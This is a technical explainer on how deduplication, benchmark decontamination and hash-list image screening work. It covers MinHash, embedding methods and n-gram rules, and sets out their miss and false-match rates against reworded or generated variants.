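# Do reworded text and generated image variants defeat duplicate checks on training data and benchmarks?

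## Background: checks that work by finding copies

A duplicate check compares a text or image with a collection of others and flags it if it appears to be a copy of one of them. AI developers and auditors use these checks for three jobs. Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated items from a model's training data. Decontamination searches that data for questions from benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models, and removes any it finds. Screening compares images against a known-content list, a database of codes computed from images already identified as illegal or banned.

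Developers built most of these checks to find copies that look like their originals. Language and image models can now produce generated variants, which are versions of a text or image that keep the content but change the form. These variants matter more for some uses of the checks than for others, because the checks are meant to guarantee different things in each use.

### What each job promises

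Web text contains many duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a single 61-word sentence of filler about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a popular collection of web text whose makers had already tried to remove duplicates. A model trained on that many copies of a sentence tends to memorize it. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output verbatim, and deduplication cut that rate by a factor of ten. Deduplication is meant to stop any passage from influencing the model disproportionately just because it is repeated on the web, so a few leftover copies do little harm.

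Decontamination is meant to keep benchmark questions, and items equivalent to them, out of training data, so that a benchmark score shows how a model handles questions it has not seen. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, define contamination as unintended overlap between training and test data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. The Olmo team had run a standard decontamination and reported ZebraLogic scores, and has since fixed the error. Because word-for-word copies are the easiest kind to find, this looks like a fault in running the check rather than a limit of the method.

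Checking against a known-content list has the narrower aim of blocking every image already on the list. It does not protect against images that nobody has listed. Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items for known child sexual abuse material before training its models in 2025, and removed 1,098,047 of them. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376. The rest were false alarms, which the company retracted from its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material.

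### Representation, comparison, threshold

All of these checks convert each item into a representation that is easy to compare, compare it with a reference, and flag the item if the similarity passes a threshold. The reference is the rest of the dataset in deduplication, the benchmark in decontamination, and the list of images to screen for in image screening. A check's quality depends mostly on its representation, which should discard the differences that could hide a copy and keep the similarities that reveal one.

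The strictest representation is a cryptographic hash, a short code of fixed length computed from the bytes of a file. Identical files give identical codes, and changing one character changes the code completely, so the check only tests whether two codes match and needs no similarity threshold. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that exact matching alone removed 66% of the documents collected for the model, leaving 12.7 billion.

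Looser checks on text usually measure n-gram overlap, which is whether two texts share a run of n consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reflection, the company behind the language model Beam, removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any benchmark item (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The percentage is a share of the benchmark item's runs, so it doesn't fall when the question appears in a long web page. The counterpart for images is a perceptual hash, a code that changes little when someone slightly alters the picture.

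An embedding tries to capture content instead of form. It is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes for a text or image so that similar items get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM × DATA*, list embedding-based clustering beside exact string matching and hashing as an established way to deduplicate. It costs more, since a neural network has to process every item.

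### Four levels of sameness

Whether a check works depends on what counts as a copy. Suppose a benchmark contains the question "A train leaves at 3:40 pm and arrives at 5:15 pm. How many minutes does the trip take?" The training data might contain any of the following.

| Level | Item in the training data |
|---|---|
| Identical bytes | A train leaves at 3:40 pm and arrives at 5:15 pm. How many minutes does the trip take? |
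| Nearly identical form | A train leaves at 3:40 pm and arrives at 5:15 pm. How many minutes does the journey take? |
| Same meaning | How long in minutes is a rail journey that starts at twenty to four in the afternoon and ends at a quarter past five? |
| Same use | To find the minutes between two clock times on one day, turn each into minutes after midnight and subtract the earlier from the later. |

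A cryptographic hash finds only the identical text in the table. Beam's rule also finds the version with "journey". If each word counts as one token, the 18-word question has six runs of 13 tokens. Four of the six are unchanged, and that 67% is above the 30% cut-off. The reworded question scores zero because it shares no two consecutive words with the original. An embedding may place it close to the original, and an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether two items are duplicates, would probably recognise it.

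Unlike the other rows, the last row states a rule. It doesn't mention a train or ask a question, but a model that has learned it can answer the benchmark item. The relation runs only one way, because memorising "95 minutes" does not teach a model the rule.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The duplicate can be a restatement of the same task, a broader task that includes it, or a text that supplies the key insight. For example, they found a duplicate of an exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function for the same purpose, with different names and a different method.

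Going this far is awkward because any school textbook contains something like the fourth row, and pupils who study from one aren't considered to be cheating. Whether such items belong in the training data depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, so it can't be decided from a similarity score.

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) defines two documents as effective duplicates if both move a model's parameters in nearly the same direction during training, so whether they count as duplicates depends on the model. By this measure, a text and its translation were often no more alike than two unrelated English texts for weaker models, but were clearly more alike for stronger ones. A pair that repeats meaning harmlessly for a small model can therefore act more like a true repeat for a large one, even when the dataset is the same.

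### Two error rates and one threshold

A check's miss rate is the share of true copies that it fails to flag, and its false-match rate is the share of unrelated items that it flags. Papers often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and precision, which is the share of flags that are correct.

In practice, the similarity scores of true copies and unrelated items overlap, so no threshold separates them without error. Spiesberger and colleagues examined pairs of benchmark and training items that were already among the most similar 0.1%. Between 60% and 85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, but almost none were at the low end of the sample. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore produce a fair number of false alarms and still miss every duplicate below it. Lowering the threshold catches more duplicates but produces more false alarms, and raising it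 does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better representation or a second check on the pairs the first one flags.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed match does compared with a wrong flag. The Beam team designed its deduplication pipeline for high recall and accepts some false positives, which seems sensible when a wrong flag loses one web page among billions. In image screening, a wrong flag can lead to a report to the authorities. Even so, an Amazon spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company chose an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

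In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) repeated that 99.60% of the flags were false positives. That is a share of the flags, not the false-match rate. Amazon scanned "billions" of items, and even if that means only two billion, 1,093,671 wrong flags come to a false-match rate of about 0.05%. Nearly all the flags were wrong because listed images were so rare among the items scanned. Neither percentage gives the miss rate, which depends on how many listed images were among the items that passed.

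### Where variants come from

An error rate holds for the kind of copies on which someone measured it, and copies arise in at least three ways.

Many duplicates are accidental. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 came from templates, such as two flight advertisements that were identical except for the cities, the months and the number of flights a week. On news sites, the same article often appears in several places. They counted 3.04% of C4 and 13.63% of RealNews, a collection of news articles, as near-duplicates. Because nobody was trying to disguise these copies, they keep most of their wording, and checks that compare wording detect them well.

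Routine production of synthetic data is another source, and now a very large one. Developers short of good text have language models rewrite the text they already have. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, released 486 billion tokens of web text rewritten into forms such as tables, question-and-answer lists and tutorials, and they cite an earlier project that rephrased two trillion tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that rewards its rewriting model for staying faithful to the source, and reports that the rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition. Developers want these variants, and deduplicating by meaning could delete them. But if the source text contains a benchmark question, a faithful rewriter will reproduce it in new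 words.

Checks that compare wording can miss repeated content in synthetic text, because a model asked to write the same lesson twice will usually word it differently. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports that MinHash, a fast way of estimating n-gram overlap, found only 1,729 near-duplicates in a corpus of 159.6 million synthetic documents. It concludes that the content is highly diverse, with negligible redundancy. The result shows that the documents rarely share long stretches of wording, but not that they rarely share content. Kazdan and colleagues looked at embeddings of another synthetic corpus, 44 million rewritten web documents. As the corpus grew, nearest neighbours began to move closer together faster than the early trend predicted. This began at a corpus size about ten times smaller than for ordinary web text. They didn't measure QVAC's corpus, but their finding is a reason to run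 the same test on it.

Finally, some people want a copy to go unnoticed, such as someone who distributes banned images or a developer who wants a better score. Cheng and colleagues think that companies seldom train directly on benchmark data, but they also cite work in which training on translated test sets raised scores on the English originals and existing detection methods missed it. The miss rate for accidental copies is a poor guide to how often a check will miss deliberate ones. Even if a check misses only 2% of accidental copies, a person trying to get past it will look for the kinds of copies it misses. A check that is good enough for cleaning a web crawl may therefore be inadequate as evidence that nobody cheated.

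### Cheap variants and cheap judges

People could always paraphrase a question or redraw a picture, but generators have made doing so cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the same fall at about 47% a quarter. In one case, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Rewriting also requires a far less capable model than the best available. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, using generators with more than a billion parameters, a small size by current standards,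 brought no consistent benefit.

The same fall in price also helps people who check for duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues computed embeddings for 260 gigabytes of training text in about two days on eight GPUs, then had a language model judge the closest matches to each benchmark item. That text included all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data but only a 1% sample of its far larger pretraining data.

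Judging every pair is still too expensive. If one judgement costs roughly 0.04 cents, comparing 1,000 benchmark questions with each of the 9.7 billion documents left in Olmo 3's corpus after deduplication would cost almost $4 billion. Judging only the 100 most similar documents for each question would cost $40. In practice, the judge is therefore applied only to documents that a cheaper comparison has already selected, and a variant that this comparison ranks too low is never judged.

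## Removing repeated documents from a training corpus

A web crawl contains far more repetition than a developer wants to train on. Repetition wastes computing because returns diminish rapidly once a document has appeared more than a handful of times, according to earlier work cited in *Olmo 3*. It also leads to memorisation. When Lee and colleagues prompted a model trained on C4 with the first 32 tokens of passages that had duplicates in that corpus, the model continued with nearly the original text over 40% of the time.

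Repetition also skews the data. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but one contained 250,933 documents. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) found about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and about 318,000 copies of an icon meaning "Image not found" in a set of 440 million captioned web images.

Developers look for repeats in up to three steps. They match hashes of whole documents, then use MinHash to find documents with very similar wording, and in some pipelines they also compare embeddings to find documents with very similar content. The step that needs the least compute runs first, so that the more demanding steps have fewer documents to process.

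### Exact hashing

In exact hashing, a program computes a hash of each document's text and keeps one document per hash. Sorting the hashes puts equal ones next to each other, so the program doesn't have to compare documents in pairs, which makes the step practical for any corpus. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-trillion-token English corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan from twelve years of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Exact hashing reduced the crawled documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. Much of this repetition occurs because the crawler visits the same pages many times.

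False matches are practically impossible with exact matching, but any difference between two documents causes a miss. In a collection of news sentences, Lee and colleagues found a pair whose only difference in wording or punctuation was a comma after "1979".

Matching long passages catches more repetition than matching whole documents. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one string and sorted every suffix of it, meaning the text from each position to the end. Sorting puts repeated passages next to each other, so the program can cut any repeat of 50 tokens or more. *Olmo 3* describes a similar step for repeats of at least 500 bytes, which removed 14% of the text left after document-level deduplication. Most of that was presumably boilerplate such as headers and footers. But Lee and colleagues point out that a credit line often repeats across documents, so cutting repeats could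 remove the attribution and leave the content.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" reports that 77% of the C4 documents MinHash removed also contained a 50-token passage that appeared word for word elsewhere. Reworded documents rarely keep such a passage.

### MinHash and its match probability

MinHash starts by turning each document into a set of shingles, which are all the runs of $n$ consecutive words in it. The similarity of two documents with shingle sets $A$ and $B$ is their Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

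$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Changing a few words can lower this similarity measure considerably. A document of 104 words has 100 five-word shingles, if none repeats. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 95 of 105 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.90. Changing three words, spaced well apart, lowers the similarity to 85 out of 115, or 0.74. A thorough rewording keeps few runs of five words and may score 0.2 or less.

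Comparing the full sets would take too long, so MinHash shortens them. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents get the same smallest number when the lowest-numbered shingle in their combined set belongs to both. Every shingle in that set is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability of this is the documents' Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of smallest numbers, called its signature, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the similarity.

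Even short signatures are too many to compare in pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing gets round this by cutting each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on all $r$ numbers in at least one band, which a program can find by sorting, as with exact hashes. If their similarity is $s$, a given band agrees with probability $s^r$, and the probability that at least one band agrees is

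$$P(s)=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates from FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens, by hashing each document's five-word shingles and comparing the hashes in 14 bands of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 hashes match in at least one band. At a similarity of 0.8, a given band matches with probability $0.8^8$, or about 0.168. The probability that none of the 14 bands matches is $0.832^{14}$, or about 0.076, so the method catches roughly 92% of such pairs. At a similarity of 0.2, it flags only about 0.004% of pairs, or one in 28,000.

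*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a much larger setting, with 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these match probabilities for the two:

| Jaccard similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.4% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

The larger setting has a sharper cut-off, but it needs 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues thought the computation saved by using 112 was worth the extra uncertainty near the threshold. The extra hashes don't help find reworded text, which MinHash misses in both settings because rewording changes the shingles it compares.

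### Settings that change what MinHash finds

A technical report that mentions only the use of MinHash leaves out most of what a reader needs to know, because the settings determine which near-duplicates are caught. *ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) describes a language model for manufacturing texts whose training data was deduplicated using MinHash with 20 bands of 20 hashes. The total of 400 hashes is more than three times the number used for FineWeb, but by the MinHash banding formula, this setup catches only about 21% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8. It catches 92% at a similarity of about 0.9.

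The similarity between two texts also depends on the type of shingle. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, uses the same 14 bands of 8 as FineWeb, but its shingles are runs of five characters instead of five words. One changed word in a 104-word text changes only about ten of the several hundred character shingles, so the similarity stays near 0.97, where word shingles would give 0.90. Unrelated texts in the same language also share many character shingles by chance. A threshold of 0.8 therefore corresponds to different amounts of shared wording in the two corpora.

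Some pipelines check the candidates again. The Olmo team computed the Jaccard similarity of every pair within each candidate group of web pages. Lee and colleagues required an edit similarity above 0.8. To calculate edit similarity, they divided the number of token edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from one. Penedo and colleagues skipped the second check and treated every candidate pair as duplicates. A second check can rule out pairs that matched in a band by chance, but it can't find duplicates that didn't match in any band.

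Grouping matched documents can also delete documents that aren't duplicates. If document A matches C and C matches B, the FineWeb procedure puts all three in one group and keeps one at random, even if A and B don't match each other. The documents at the two ends of a long chain of matches may have little in common, but the procedure still deletes all but one document in the chain.

### How much of the crawl to compare

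Penedo and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all 96 of FineWeb's web snapshots hardly improved model performance compared with no deduplication. They started with the newest snapshot and compared each older one with those already processed, which removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots. They then trained a model on a sample of the 4 trillion tokens that remained.

To find out why, they took a 2013 snapshot and trained one model on the tenth that deduplication had kept and another on the part it had removed, after deduplicating that part by itself. The model trained on the removed part was better. The kept part contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so a rule that deletes whatever reappears can keep the worse pages.

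They then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens and worked much better. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing duplicates in groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few copies of a page can do harm.

*Olmo 3* describes a different approach to the same problem. Its developers deduplicated the whole web pool aggressively, with MinHash removing 23% of what remained after exact hashing. They then deliberately repeated high-quality documents, mostly keeping any one kind of data to between four and seven repeats. This makes it less important that deduplication discards useful repetition, because the developers choose afterwards what to repeat, but that choice relies on their measure of quality. They also ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the web pool, so that step would have missed copies in different parts.

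### SemDeDup: comparing embeddings

Abbas and colleagues designed SemDeDup to find copies whose wording or appearance has changed. They define semantic duplicates as items that carry largely the same information but look different to a person, such as two crops of one photograph, or two sentences with the same structure and a few synonyms swapped. They class photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks as semantically redundant rather than as duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader definition for benchmarks, which counts a text as a duplicate if it teaches the key step.

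The procedure has four steps:

1. Embed every item with an existing model. Abbas and colleagues used CLIP for images and a small language model, OPT, for text.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of $k$ centres. They used 50,000 clusters for the images and 11,000 for C4.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
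4. Treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates, keep one item from each group and delete the rest.

Comparing images only within clusters reduces the number of comparisons for the 440 million images from about $1.9\times10^{17}$ to about $4.6\times10^{12}$. The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model on the full set.

The threshold affects both how much data is removed and what kind. On the image set, a cut-off of 0.97 removed 28% of the data, 0.93 removed 37%, about 0.88 removed half and 0.74 removed 80%. The strictest settings mostly found the same picture with different margins, crops or colours, while looser ones increasingly removed different pictures of similar things. Similarly, strict thresholds on text found template pages that differed in a place name or a personal name, while looser ones removed some of a cluster of separately written advertisements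 for Nike shoes.

Abbas and colleagues chose the threshold by the size of dataset they wanted. They ran the procedure on a tenth of the clusters, measured how much each threshold removed, and interpolated to reach the target. That is reasonable for saving computation, and the model trained on half the images lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. But because they chose how much to remove, a figure such as "50% removed" doesn't mean that half of the data consisted of copies.

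NVIDIA has built this method's steps into NeMo Curator, its toolkit for preparing training data. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that a SemDeDup-style step removed about 30% of the training videos for the Cosmos models, keeping the highest-resolution version from each group of duplicates.

Armingaud and Besançon applied MinHash and SemDeDup to 21 million manufacturing documents from FineWeb, which together removed about 80% of them. FineWeb's makers had deduplicated each snapshot separately, so many of the removed documents were probably the same pages from different snapshots. Training on the smaller corpus took a third less time. Their pipeline splits long documents into 512-token chunks and averages the chunks' embeddings, so two manuals could have similar embeddings even if one section differs completely.

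### Why one cut-off doesn't fit every text

Li and colleagues added a semantic step after MinHash in CuraWeb because MinHash missed two kinds of repetition. The first was template pages, such as salary calculators for each US state, which share fewer shingles because the numbers and names change. Some groups contained hundreds of thousands of these pages. The second was versions of a page crawled at different times, with enough small updates to fall below the MinHash threshold. MinHash removed 65.8% of the 23.3 billion documents that had passed the quality filters, and the semantic step removed 19.4% of the remainder.

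They object to deleting every document whose similarity to another exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.95. Embedding models spread their similarities differently, so a score of 0.95 may mean much closer agreement with one model than with another. Technical documents also share a dense vocabulary, which makes their embeddings similar even when their content differs.

To see how serious this was, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o label pairs of documents with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00. With the embedding model they chose, 37.5% of the pairs above 0.99 were not duplicates. The share was 54.5% between 0.95 and 0.96, and 85% between 0.90 and 0.92. They call these false positive rates, but, like Amazon's 99.60%, the figures are shares of the flagged pairs, not false-match rates. A developer who deletes a document on a single match at 0.95 still discards a lot of distinct text.

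CuraWeb uses a points system instead. A match above 0.99 is worth 8 points, falling in steps to 2 points for a match between 0.90 and 0.92. It flags a document as redundant only if its matches total more than 10 points, so a single match is not enough. This lowered the share of wrong flags to 28% in the top interval and 44% in the bottom one.

The semantic step also seems to have removed a disproportionate amount of the technical text that the system was meant to protect. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics pages made up 25.1% of the corpus before the step and 19.5% after it. If those shares hold for the whole corpus, such pages were nearly half of what the step removed. Many may have been calculators and conversion tables, whose loss would do little harm. But the same drop would occur if the check mistook distinct technical documents for duplicates, and only examining a sample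 of the deleted pages could show which happened.

### Matches in neighbouring clusters

SemDeDup applies its similarity threshold only to pairs within the same cluster, so two copies in different clusters both survive, however similar they are. Using fewer, larger clusters reduces this risk but requires more comparisons. Abbas and colleagues found that the choice between 10,000 and 70,000 clusters made little difference to the trained model, but this doesn't show how many pairs of copies were split between clusters.

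Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SieveIVF*, measured the separation directly in four sets of ten million image embeddings from the pipeline that prepares training data for Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models. The images show web pages, science and engineering pages, tables, and scenes containing text. For a sample of 100,000 images from each set, they found the closest true matches by exhaustive comparison. They then recorded how far out a search starting from the nearest of 2,400 clusters would have to go to reach all of those matches.

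For three of the sets, searching the nearest cluster was typically enough to find every match. For the tables, the search typically had to extend to the fifth-nearest cluster, and for a tenth of the images it had to extend to the sixteenth or beyond. On data like the tables, searching only one cluster would miss at least one match for more than half of the images that have any. These misses matter less than the figure suggests, because an image with several matches needs only one of them to be found.

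SieveIVF searches outward from the nearest cluster and stops after a set number of consecutive clusters without a match. With that number set to eight, it ran 4.1 to 7.6 times faster on the Tencent data than a search through a fixed number of clusters, and recall fell by 0.03 to 1.13 percentage points. An auditor could reasonably ask for the loss in recall from any pipeline that clusters before comparing.

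The Tencent thresholds support Li and colleagues' objection to a universal cut-off. All four sets use the same embeddings, but inspecting samples from each led to different thresholds: 0.85 for web pages, 0.90 for science pages, and 0.93 for tables and scenes. Repetition also varied widely. About 91% of the scene images had no match above their threshold, compared with 30% of the tables.

### Reading the removal shares

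The share of a corpus that a developer removed is often the only number available about a deduplication step. These are the shares for the pipelines described above:

| Corpus | Method | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb, raw web pages | Exact hashing | 77.6% |
| CuraWeb, after filtering | MinHash | 65.8% |
| *Olmo 3*, web pages after exact hashing | MinHash | 23% |
| *Olmo 3*, academic PDFs | MinHash | 2.3% |
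| CuraWeb, after MinHash | Embeddings, points system | 19.4% |
| Cosmos, videos | Embeddings | about 30% |
| ManufactuBERT, manufacturing pages | MinHash and embeddings | about 80% |

These shares are weak evidence of how well each check worked. A high share can mean a repetitive source, a loose threshold or a weak earlier step, and a low one can mean clean data or a check that misses most copies. For the Olmo PDFs, the low figure of 2.3% is plausible because the developers had already collected unique files, and academic papers repeat less than web pages. The same figure for a corpus of generated text would be very weak evidence that the data was clean.

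Wrongly deleting distinct documents is easier to detect than missing reworded duplicates. A developer can look for signs of wrong deletions, such as a subject that shrinks sharply or a sample of deleted pages with little in common. Missed rewordings leave hardly any signs, because the corpus still looks diverse by every measure based on wording.

### Rewording as a source of training data

The developer deliberately generated some of those rewordings, as when Niklaus and colleagues had models rewrite web text. A semantic check treats ten faithful rewritings of one page as a dense group of matches, so they would be among the first documents removed under CuraWeb's points system.

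The order of deduplication and rewriting matters. Deduplicating the source pages first avoids rewriting the same page many times. A semantic check run after rewriting may remove the new versions as duplicates, unless the developer exempts them or sets a separate limit for them. A simpler control is to record the source page of each generated document and cap the number of versions per page, which requires no similarity score. This works only for text that the developer generated or received with such a record. For machine-written pages in a web crawl, the developer has to rely on the similarity check.

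### What deduplication can promise

MinHash is fairly reliable at catching accidental repetition. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, it misses about 1% of pairs at a similarity of 0.85. It is even less likely to miss a copy in a large group of duplicates, because each copy can match any of the others, and large groups skew a corpus most. Some pairs below the threshold will remain, which most developers can accept.

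Suppose instead that a corpus contains 1,000 rewordings of one article, and any two of them have a Jaccard similarity of 0.2. The same MinHash setting would match about 18 of their 499,500 pairs, so more than 980 of the 1,000 documents would stay in the corpus.

Embeddings can greatly reduce the number of reworded duplicates in a corpus, but the published figures don't show by how much. Abbas and colleagues judged SemDeDup by the models trained on its output, and Li and colleagues' labels measure how often documents are wrongly flagged, so neither result gives a miss rate for reworded text. A developer can honestly claim to have thinned out documents that a particular embedding model places close together, but that doesn't establish how much the remaining ones affect a model.

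The claim is weakest for a document with only one reworded copy. In CuraWeb, a single match counts for at most 8 of the 10 points, so two documents that restate each other and resemble nothing else will both stay, even at a similarity of 1. This is sensible for deduplication, but it would be a serious gap in a search for benchmark questions, where the developer may need to find a single reworded copy.

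## Checking training text against benchmark questions

In decontamination, a developer searches the training data for text that reveals any of a few thousand benchmark questions, whereas deduplication compares billions of documents with each other. Because the list is much shorter, the developer can use far more computation per question, which helps when even a single reworded copy matters.

A thorough search has five steps. The developer chooses the benchmarks, looks for shared wording, uses embeddings to retrieve training items with similar content, has an LLM judge decide which of those are duplicates, and finally removes them and reports the result. Many developers skip the embeddings and the judge.

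### Choosing the benchmarks

Checking training text protects only the benchmarks whose matches are removed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, scanned all the models' training data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. That is enough to protect the reported scores, but anyone who tests the models on another benchmark should first repeat the search, which is possible because the team has released its pretraining data and code.

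The developer must also decide which parts of a benchmark to look for. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, includes training questions that developers are free to use, so the K2 team counted only matches with the test questions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that compares only problem statements, so it can't find training text that contains a benchmark's answers without its questions.

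### Rules for shared wording

Most published rules treat a training document as contaminated if it shares a long enough run of text with a benchmark item. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus of machine-translated text, traces this practice to OpenAI's GPT-3. Spiesberger and colleagues collected the rules developers disclosed for nine models. The table gives the rules for seven of those models and for K2-Horizon.

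| Model | What the developer looked for |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | A shared 13-gram |
| GPT-4 | A shared run of 50 characters |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A shared 13-gram |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A shared 10-gram |
| Olmo 3 | A shared 13-gram, then further checks on the documents with a hit |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matches, shared substrings and shared 20-grams |
| Gemini 2.5 | Shared n-grams, plus a semantic check with no details |
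| K2-Horizon | An overlap score of at least 0.85, built up from shared 8-grams |

There is no consensus on how long the run of matching text should be. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine models and found that only Gemini 2.5's documentation mentions a check that compares meaning. They add that newer releases either don't mention decontamination or refer the reader to an older document.

The length of the matched run matters because a few edits can break every long run. Suppose a web page quotes a 30-word question but changes its tenth and twentieth words. No run of 13 words survives, so a 13-gram rule misses the copy. Seven of the original 23 runs of 8 words survive, so a rule that needs only one of them finds the copy, but a rule that needs half of them doesn't.

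Short runs, however, cause false matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Two of its algebra questions ask about different theorems but offer the same four combinations of "true" and "false" as answers, so an n-gram rule can match them on the answers alone.

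The K2 team's scoring reduces this problem. The team's software, adapted from a tool by the Allen Institute for AI, indexes the 8-token sequences in every benchmark item, looks for them in each training document, and extends any match token by token. Rare sequences add more to the score than common ones, short questions have to match more closely than long ones, and a document scores higher if it copies the answer as well as the question.

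At the cut-off of 0.85, the scan found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 172,000 of them scored 0.95 or higher, so they were nearly exact copies. Of all matches, 85% involved MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Even in the dataset with the highest match rate, only 0.026% of documents matched. These low rates are weak evidence about reworded questions, because *K2-Horizon* states that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated items. The training data includes roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which could include such items.

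### What a wording check leaves behind

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for fine-tuning a language model, shows that such a check can miss more contamination than it finds. It took about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each benchmark item and dropped any training example that contained at least half of the phrases from any one item. This test found 26 contaminated pairs. The team then ran a dense search, which compares embeddings. They reviewed the candidates by hand and confirmed another 42 pairs.

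The wording test therefore caught 38% of the 68 confirmed pairs. Most of the 68 were problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, copied verbatim or lightly reformatted rather than thoroughly reworded. Mathematical notation may explain some of the misses, since people can type the same formula in several ways. The true share could be lower, because the count leaves out any pair that both methods missed.

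In the best-known demonstration with real rewordings, from 2023, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the MMLU test questions and then trained Llama 2 models on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4. A check for n-gram overlap detected none of the reworded questions.

This was a deliberate worst case. The models went through the reworded test set 16 times, and the researchers had kept only rewordings that an automatic check failed to flag. The experiment shows that severely contaminated training data can pass an n-gram scan, but not how often such a scan misses rewordings that weren't selected to evade detection.

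### Retrieving candidates and judging them

Yang and colleagues proposed a two-step remedy. An embedding search first retrieves the training items most similar to each benchmark question. A strong language model (they used GPT-4) then checks whether each retrieved item is a rewording of the question.

The judge replaces a fixed similarity threshold, which worked badly even within MMLU. A threshold of 0.8 suited the algebra questions but missed reworded sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 produced many false matches in algebra, where even different questions have similar embeddings.

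The comparison used pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects. Half the pairs contained a question and a reworded copy of it, and the other half were random. Each method's score is its F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and equals 1 when the method makes no errors. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the three subjects.

| Method | Reworded in English | Reworded in Chinese |
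|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, first model | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 |
| Retrieval and judge | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

In two of the three subjects, the first embedding model alone did slightly better than the judge on English rewordings. The judge's advantage was that it worked in every subject and in both languages. However, random pairs are easy to reject, and in a real search the judge sees only the closest matches to each question, which include many distinct questions on the same topic.

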